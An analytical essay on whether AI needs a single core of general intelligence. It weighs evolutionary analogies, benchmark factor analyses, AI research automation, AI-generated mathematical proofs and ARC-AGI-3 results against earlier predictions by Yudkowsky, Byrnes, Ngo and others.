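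The weakest part of this case is the claim that evolution had rich feedback. An animal's whole life affects how many offspring it leaves, but that is a single number, and much of it is luck. Gradient descent gets far more information from each test. A programmer who changed a billion weights one at a time would have to run the network about a billion times to find the slope for each. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, finds all the slopes with about as much computation as three runs. But those slopes show only how to adjust a design that somebody has already chosen. If the missing ideas are about the design itself, better feedback on the weights may not help anyone find them.

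### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky separately argues against using biological quantities to forecast AI. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists mostly of imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. One is Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but strong AI didn't follow.

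A human brain also uses about 20 watts of power. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that machines and brains use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because people don't know how either one uses it. He rejects estimates of all the computation in evolutionary history for the same reason.

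In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, people can build AGI from the first date t at which

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where H is the available computation, K is people's knowledge, and R is the computation they need with that knowledge. H is easy to graph. Nobody knows how to measure K, and almost nothing is known about R. Evolution supplies one point on R, for a process with no knowledge at all.

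Yudkowsky tested this view against the history of AI. Cotra's forecast assumed that better methods halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years, or about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. If better methods did nothing else, someone using 2006 methods could have matched any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. That seems very unlikely, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

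Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report did not assume transformative AI would come from the methods of 2020. It estimated when people could afford one particular route to it. He reasoned that somebody would probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the arrival date. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked rather good, because it covered 2010 to 2020 with a generous margin of error, at a time when people usually ignored the subject.

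Yudkowsky replies that an upper limit requires a route that works. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the size of a human brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would be a strong contender after decades of further work on methods and training environments.

The evidence so far favors Karnofsky's side of that exchange. OpenAI's models have kept improving well past GPT-4, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the assumptions people challenged in the report mostly held up. But the report's forecast date was wrong, mainly because methods improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. The error was in K, which nobody can estimate by studying brains or worms.

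### Will engineers search for a learner or write one?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubts that engineers will repeat evolution's procedure at all. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he describes a picture he thinks is common. People run an outer search, the search works out from scratch how intelligence works, and the inner learner that results is an AGI that its makers don't understand. Byrnes expects them to write the learning algorithm themselves, and prefers this comparison:

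| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| --- | --- |
| Genome | The program that engineers write |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Evolution isn't in the table because the engineers have taken its place.

Byrnes points out that people had invented every learning algorithm that was well known when he wrote. He suggests that search is the better way to design something that is quick to run, so that it can be tested millions of times, and too complicated for people to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks in photographs meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm meets neither, because it may take weeks to run and its principles can be as simple as "things tend to be localised in time and space". If each candidate needs a month to show what it can learn, ten years of testing one at a time would give 120 results.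 If each result shows only whether the latest change helped, the search would yield 120 bits, about as much information as 15 typed letters, which might be enough to tune a few settings but not to design a mind.

A network that learns its own methods may also run them slowly. If it needs to sort a list, it has to build a sorting procedure out of multiplications, although its chip could sort the list directly in a tiny fraction of the time. This objection is weaker than it was in 2021, because language models can now write and run ordinary programs for such tasks.

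The biggest problem for Byrnes's argument is that gradient descent had already found a kind of inner learner. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and nobody had written the procedure it used. Byrnes knew this but didn't think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI, partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. He also saw a conflict in training one system both to know things and to learn them, since a system that starts out knowing more gains less from learning.

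Training on ordinary text eases this conflict. A news report or a novel contains names and events that are new even to a model trained on a great deal of text, and the model predicts the later pages better if it learns from the earlier ones. One training run can therefore improve both what the model knows and how well it learns, without testing each change over a separate lifetime.

Search has since improved on human-written learning rules too. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used search to adjust the rule by which game-playing programs learn from reward. The rule it found beat the best human-written ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games. People still designed the framework within which the rule could vary, so the work combines Byrnes's picture with the one he rejects.

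### Evolution as a recipe

The computer scientist Jeff Clune thinks engineers should take evolution as a model. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he describes the usual approach to AI as finding the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then fitting them together. There may be hundreds of blocks, and nobody knows how hard it will be to make them work as one system. Clune proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would find and combine the blocks automatically. They would search for network designs and learning algorithms, and generate the problems the learners practise on. He finds this promising because evolution on Earth is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. But he wants to use far less computation than evolution did by building on existing techniques, including gradient descent.

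Clune and three colleagues built a small example of the third part, a program called POET. It generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, trains walkers on them, and moves walkers between courses when that helps. Some walkers used a gait learned on one course to master another that the researchers couldn't teach by direct training. Engineers can learn from evolution that the best route to a difficult skill may go through problems that look unrelated to it. But the programmers had decided what a course could contain, and the walkers learned only to walk.

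In 2025 Clune and others applied the idea to a program that uses a language model to write software. Their Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of old versions, and builds new ones from them, including from some that aren't the best so far. Its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the result is evidence that search can make better use of an existing intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that a similar search could produce one from nothing.

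Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that people who build language models are making ghosts rather than animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution built much of what it needs into its brain. A language model starts with random weights and learns to imitate what people have written. Karpathy called this training "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the starting point animals inherit. He thought language models might gradually become more like animals or remain as different from them as planes are from birds.

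Karpathy compares training on text with evolution, while Byrnes compares training with childhood. Both comparisons are sensible, because training starts from scratch, as evolution did, but also fills a learner with facts, as childhood does. They have different implications for what engineers should build next. Karpathy's comparison suggests that a trained language model is only ready to start learning as an animal does, while Byrnes's suggests that the learning algorithm itself needs more work.

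### What the aeroplane comparison supports

Aircraft designers are the standard example of engineers who matched evolution without repeating it. Byrnes notes that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but ran no evolutionary search over wings. They watched how birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and built gliders that did the same. When a glider of 1901 lifted much less than published tables had led them to expect, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings. They worked with a formula:

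lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is the same for every wing. Earlier designers usually used 0.005 for k, but the Wrights found that it should be about 0.0033, so those designers had overestimated lift by about 50%.

The Wright brothers' wind-tunnel work supports the idea that engineers can aim at a target and skip most of evolution's work. But the Wrights could tell in the tunnel that a wing with more lift was better, long before anyone flew on it, and they had a formula connecting the result to a full-sized machine. AI researchers have plenty of measurements but no accepted formula connecting them to general intelligence. If such a formula exists, evolution doesn't provide it, just as birds didn't provide the formula for lift.

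People have also drawn wrong estimates from birds. In 1888 the geologist Joseph LeConte argued in *Popular Science Monthly* that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and that engineers couldn't hope to build a machine more effective than an animal. He concluded that a flying machine was impossible, since it would weigh at least 300 pounds with its engine, fuel and operator. The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. LeConte knew that flight was possible, but his weight limit was wrong because a petrol engine and a fixed wing use energy very differently from muscles and feathers. This illustrates Yudkowsky's argument about computation with a case whose outcome is known.

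Engineers have copied brains with some success. The layered vision networks behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition descend from a 1980 design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on the visual cortex. The transformer has no such origin. Copying can save engineers from having to search, but they need to know which features of a brain matter, and that knowledge comes from neuroscience rather than from the fact that brains evolved.

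### Demski's unlimited retries

An audience member compared Demski and Benson-Tilsen's argument to whack-a-mole. Demski suggested a fix whenever Benson-Tilsen named something language models couldn't do, so the audience member thought Demski should expect more problems that nobody had yet named. Demski accepted the comparison but replied that AI researchers can fail as often as they like and keep trying, which doesn't require anyone to have a design already.

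How much retrying helps depends on the odds of each attempt. If every attempt has an independent chance p of finding a missing idea, the chance of finding it within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95% if p is 1%, but 0.03% if p is one in a million. We can't tell from evolution's success which value of p is closer to the truth for human researchers. Demski therefore relied on their recent record, particularly two changes of method.

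The first GPT models learned only to predict text, so at best they could match what people were able to write in large amounts. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had also learned from people's ratings of its answers. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so this raised the limit on how good its answers could be. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model it had trained on problems with checkable answers. This training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, even if no person would have thought of it. Demski inferred that AI companies can change methods when one stops working.

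Benson-Tilsen wasn't persuaded, because he thought AI systems could keep learning new tasks without becoming more creative. He argued that most people never have the kind of creative idea he meant, and that someone with ten times as much free time won't have ten times as many. Even if AI took over much of the routine work, he doubted that research leading to AGI would go more than twice as fast. He also objected that text contains few traces of how people discover things. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, so a model's training data includes the proofs but not the process of discovering them.

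The last objection is weaker than it was for the early GPT models. A system trained by attempting problems with checkable answers produces its own false starts and learns which ones to abandon. This training doesn't help with problems whose answers nobody can check quickly, and finding a new idea about intelligence may be one of them.

Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. They had matched GPT-2 by making some changes to the design and training on the same text repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than a person. Both are right, since the result shows that methods that usually need a lot of data can learn much more from less, but not that they can improve enough to match a person.

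Demski had another answer, which doesn't depend on humans. AI systems need only become good enough at AI research to take it over, and people can measure whether they are getting closer to that.

### Who is finding new methods?

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives an unusually clear record of how people improve a training method. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have made 82 recorded improvements and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, or roughly 4% per improvement. Some changes were deeper than others, and *An apple picking model for AI R&D* singles out Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights that was invented by people and cut training time by 21%. Leading contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, which is an example of the retrying Demski describes.

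AI systems have done less well in the same contest. The evaluator METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on record number 78, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas were usable but that many weren't very original. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment in which newer models had no internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and carried out experiments, but none found a fundamentally new method.

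AI agents have also struggled with research that has no single score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a study in which agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

These tests fit Benson-Tilsen's view that the important ideas are rare and hard to produce on demand. But they are small compared with what AI companies do every day, and the models in them are no longer the newest. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The news site Infobae (2026), covering the same study, reported that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September.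 It also reported that they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One researcher said that a main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Another kind of evidence is how fast models are improving. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text that they didn't see in training, in this case the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is

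log-perplexity = −(average of ln P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next. The version of GPT-3.5 behind the first ChatGPT scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%. Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed the figures with two colleagues. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

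This shows that something changed, but not that researchers had just discovered new ways to learn. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power at once. If that is right, progress had been unusually slow before the fix, and the faster rate won't last.

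The flat stretch before 2026 may be better evidence for Demski than the drop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored almost the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress must have come from the later stages of training, including the practice on checkable problems. Kaplan points out that the score leaves out those stages, and thinks better algorithms account for most of models' recent gains in capability. So new methods made a large difference while the older one was barely improving.

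METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of this speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents weren't good enough to be the cause. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

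A doubling was the most that Benson-Tilsen thought likely, but he meant research on the missing ideas, not whatever AI companies are doing. His claim is hard to test because nobody can tell how close the companies are to the missing ideas until somebody knows what those ideas are.

### What engineers can learn from biology

Evolution gives engineers some useful limits. The human brain shows that a general intelligence can run on 20 watts and fit inside a skull. Yudkowsky is confident that a well-designed machine could also work with fewer operations than a brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. A computer can do a billion steps in a row every second. It can also simulate many slow parts running in parallel by updating them in turn, but slow parts can't simulate a long chain of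 fast steps. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires.

The size of the genome limits how much has to be built into a human-level learner. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits each would fill about 775 megabytes, including the instructions for the rest of the body. The cortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. Byrnes concludes that people learn nearly everything they know within their lifetimes. He admits that nobody knows how much information the synapses hold, but thinks the gap is too large for this to matter. A human-level learner can therefore start from a fairly short description. But 775 megabytes has room for thousands of separate mechanisms, so the limit doesn't prove that intelligence has a single core.

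None of these limits would help an engineer choose what to try first. Animals could see and run hundreds of millions of years before any of them did algebra, but engineers had computers doing algebra decades before they could build a robot that crossed a rough field. Even AI companies' measurements of their own models are a poor guide to which abilities will come next. OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation at a log-perplexity of 0.99 and began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki says it wasn't at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those points.

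Evolution is also a poor guide to when engineers will succeed. Birds had been flying for well over 100 million years when the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. Only two years earlier, discouraged by the glider trials of 1901, Wilbur had told Orville that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years.

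## Do today's AI systems show a single core?

If today's AI systems have a core of generality, training that strengthens it on some tasks should also make them better at very different ones, whereas if they have a large collection of separate skills, they should mostly improve on tasks close to those they were trained on. Gains on neighbouring tasks are weak evidence for a core, since algebra helps with physics either way. It would be stronger evidence if training a model to prove theorems also made it better at counting the people in a photograph or planning a wedding.

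Outsiders can rarely run that experiment on a leading model because they would have to train one. Most of the evidence instead comes from published test scores, which researchers analyse with the same statistics psychologists use to calculate the human g factor.

### One factor behind many tests

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed scores collected from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The data covered 96 model configurations that had all taken the same twelve tests, on subjects such as scientific knowledge, programming and paid office work. (A configuration is a model at one setting for how much it reasons, so a few models appear more than once.) Every pair of tests correlated positively. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, well above the 40% to 60% usual for g among people, though principal components account for somewhat more variation than factors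 do.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an even larger share, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found nearly the same share as Zhu across more models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, got a lower figure from a wider range of tests, including video, games and computer use. Researchers disagreed more in earlier studies. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, while Ilić and Gignac found only one in 2024.

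| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
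| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% (of the variation the tests share) |

The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on which tests it includes. The ADELE technical blog, which is about describing what AI tests demand, points out that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that nobody has done the same for AI. If every test uses only text, the analysis can't reveal a separate ability to see. Zhu's main analysis leaves out the leaderboard's only test with images because too few models had taken it.

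### How to get a general factor without a core

Suppose that twelve skills have nothing in common, and that developers have to do separate work to improve each of them. Customers want all twelve, so the developers raise every score by 20 points a year. Take models released at random times over three years, and let each score also vary independently by about 10 points (its standard deviation). Release dates then contribute a variance of 60² ÷ 12 = 300 to each test, and everything else contributes 10² = 100. Any two tests correlate at

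300 ÷ (300 + 100) = 0.75

and the first principal component captures

(1 + 11 × 0.75) ÷ 12 = 77%

of the variation. This is almost Zhu's figure, although these imaginary models have no core at all. If they had all come out within six months of each other, the component would capture only about 15%.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Across 17 tests, it also found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests of different kinds, nearly as high as the 0.79 between tests of the same kind. This could reflect a single core, but developers who improve everything at once would produce the same pattern.

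Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the part of each score that the model's release date could predict and analysing the rest. The first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models, the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. There was still one factor, and only one, strong enough to keep, so release dates probably don't fully explain it.

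Size could also explain why test scores are correlated, since a smaller version of a model is usually worse at nearly everything. When Kearns adjusted an older set of scores for each model's scale, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. But someone who believes in a core could answer that a larger network is better at everything because it has a better core, in which case the adjustment removes what they are looking for.

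Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers pay for it. Models' scores would look about the same in both worlds.

Little variation remains after accounting for the general factor. Zhu used scores on eleven tests to predict scores on the twelfth. For the tests of paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models. Three factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, but some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

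Epoch AI also found a second component, on which models scored high if they were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the article calls this component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and their skill at programming hadn't made them exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counted this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The article was written around November 2025, and a year later Claude helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, but we don't know whether Anthropic removed it by making Claude better in general or by training it on a lot of mathematics.

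### Does practice carry over?

Huan and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained a fairly small language model further on mathematics alone, in two ways. When it learned to copy worked solutions, it often got worse at other things. When it attempted problems itself and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers, it also improved in other domains. So training on mathematics can improve other abilities, depending on the kind of training. But most of the tasks in those other domains can be done by reasoning in text, unlike counting people in photographs.

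AI companies act as though they can't rely on training in one area to improve a model in others. Epoch AI notes that they spend heavily on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if they could train a strong general core, although they might still want the last few percentage points of performance in a valuable market. If the contingent view is right, models can continue to improve at almost everything, but developers will have to pay for each improvement separately.

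Outsiders could learn more by giving models a very unusual test and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. But as Epoch AI says, outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, so they don't know which tests would be unusual for them.

### New mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, by the next day independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid.

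Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try them on the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One obstacle was that an older argument by Stepanov, which settles a similar problem about function fields, relies on a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, a construction number theorists already knew. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand when X is a million.

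In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people value such problems because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Claude's chain at least resembles a new connection. Mathematicians will need months to learn how many other new ideas the proof contains, because it is very long and was released in a rough state.

There were many other results, which are better evidence of breadth than a single theorem. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems from across most of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% of these problems were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) argues that AI has become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and that this is unprecedented in the history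 of science.

These systems may simply search faster than people do, but the October solutions used far too little computing to have come from a search as large as the one OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. That search ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to To Pontiki's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026). The October solutions needed an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and even if each failure used as much computing as a success, the total comes to about 32 hours per solved problem.

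Brute search should also be best at finding counterexamples, because one lucky example is enough to refute a general claim. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%.

Some of the solutions apply existing ideas to distant problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says he found the trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". People invented the trick but had not thought of using it on these problems.

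All this is good evidence that what these models learned about mathematics works across the whole subject. It's weaker evidence for a core that extends beyond mathematics, because every branch of mathematics uses proofs, which training can reward in the same way. A record of the failures might show the limits of this ability, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't said which of the 4,000 problems its agents couldn't solve.

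### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to the definition of general intelligence. ARC Prize, which builds tests to compare how efficiently people and machines learn, designed it as a set of small games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the games. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed for each level.

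ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. With the latter software and a slightly different setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The standard software lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The other version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These features made more difference than extra reasoning did. With them, the model scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with at most 62.7% at any setting with the standard software.

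The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% score to the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. But the harness's extra features contain nothing about the games. A person doesn't have to forget every thought after each move, so 99.9% seems the fairer comparison with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models with each other. The harness also can't account for the whole improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change tripled the scores of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8%, and three times that is only about 23%.

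For Ruthenis, the core consists of building new concepts and immediately using them in plans. Astra did something very similar in one game, where it invented a compact notation for the lengths and rotations of a mechanism, then used it to write out the next several moves in order. Ruthenis suspected in 2023 that language models only fill in ready-made slots. If that is all Astra is doing, the slots have become extremely flexible.

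Between July and September the best published score rose from under 10% to nearly 100%, which might suggest that the models crossed a threshold. A smooth improvement could look the same, though. Suppose that solving a game takes 20 correct inferences in a row:

| Chance of getting each inference right | Chance of solving the game |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The underlying reliability rises gradually, and the score leaps.

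The leaderboard also contains some evidence for separate skills. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier tests, which consist of static puzzles, but it scored 2.6% on the games. The ability to solve the puzzles evidently isn't enough to play the games, though ARC Prize doesn't list which software each model used. Outsiders also don't know how many similar games Astra had practised on before the test.

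### What the same models get wrong

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary questions about text and images. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test measures whether a model correctly answers each question and slight variations of it every time. Google reports that leading models improved significantly on it over six months.

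Even a very capable model can lose marks by that standard, and people make slips too. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each version of a question right will get five versions all right only 86% of the time. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, and a test built from such questions understates how reliable models usually are.

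Tests of vision show a more specific weakness. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models spatial puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across models, misperception, most often of depth, caused 57% of the failures, while clumsy timing on the screen caused only 7%. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), no model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right, and every model failed on more than half of the same items.

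The models in *TuringSpace* often misread even the results of their own actions. A core theorist can reasonably answer that poor eyesight isn't poor intelligence, since a blind mathematician may have as much general intelligence as anyone else. But a general ability to learn from mistakes ought to have helped the models, just as someone with bad eyesight learns not to trust it and looks again.

This weakness also barely shows up in the factor analyses, because most of their tests consist of text. *HumanSightBench* found that models that were stronger overall weren't stronger at every part of seeing. For example, Astra was worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at judging colours.

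A more important gap is between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. The collection view predicts such a gap, because training can automatically reward a correct proof but not a wise business plan. If mathematical training were strengthening a core, AI should be getting better at open-ended work too. AI's weak record at inventing new training methods fits the same pattern.

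Some of the gap may come from measurement, since wise business plans are harder to count than proofs. Scientific examples are also hard to interpret. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says AI does worse the more a field depends on experiment, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (units of text) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. But physicists haven't found one either, after about a century of trying.

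### Has general AI arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in a commentary in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. They pointed to a test in which judges talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Their main argument was that it would be unfair to require a machine to be good at everything and never make mistakes, since no person meets that standard. They also argued that a machine doesn't have to think as people do.

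Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, answered that a system can approximate what intelligent people write without having general intelligence itself. That objection is weaker now than it was in February. A model can't solve an open problem by approximating what people have written, because nobody has written down the answer. The critics can still point to the gap on open-ended tasks.

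OpenAI declared the "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 in September, relying partly on the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

If general intelligence comes in degrees, today's models have a lot of it, because they learn and solve problems in many different domains, some of them new. Whether they count as AGI depends mostly on how much general intelligence the term requires. Neither answer settles whether there is a single core, since Chen and colleagues could be right even if the models consisted of ten thousand separate skills.

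### Scoring the earlier predictions

In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that scaling alone would produce a "GPT-6" that was true general AI. OpenAI has since built a GPT-6, but it trained its models on problems with checkable answers as well as scaling them. So his prediction hasn't been cleanly tested, even if its critics think GPT-6 is general AI. His suspicion that GPT-3's design would stop improving around the level he imagined for GPT-4 looks more likely to be wrong, though later models have changed in ways outsiders can't see.

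The Riemann proof doesn't count against Yudkowsky, because he had already allowed that a shallow system might prove a very hard theorem through wide memory and deep search. For the same reason, he can't use the proof as evidence that Claude has a core. After the announcement, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, because the same methods should work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That possibility is frightening, but it doesn't depend on AI having a core.

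Yudkowsky's claim that AI without much general intelligence would stall below the village idiot at science holds up less well. If today's models have the core, then training language models found it. If they don't, then AI without the core can solve research problems that almost no one can solve. Yudkowsky can discount the mathematics, but Astra was also better than the median person at working out unfamiliar games. He could answer that small games with fixed rules are very different from science. That answer would be stronger if he had said in advance which tasks a village idiot could do and a shallow system couldn't.

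Ruthenis faces a similar choice about ARC-AGI-3. Ruthenis said that nobody would reach the core by scaling up language models, but Astra came close to doing in those games what Ruthenis said only a general intelligence could do. Ruthenis could argue that the new training methods supplied the missing part, or that the games were too similar to ones Astra had practised.

Ngo was right, at least in mathematics, that AI would do better research than ordinary people before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. But in 2021 he expected theorem-proving programs to be specialised, like chess programs, and unable to do anything else. The systems now proving theorems are language models, which also write software and essays. That counts against the strongest form of the collection view, in which skills come one at a time.

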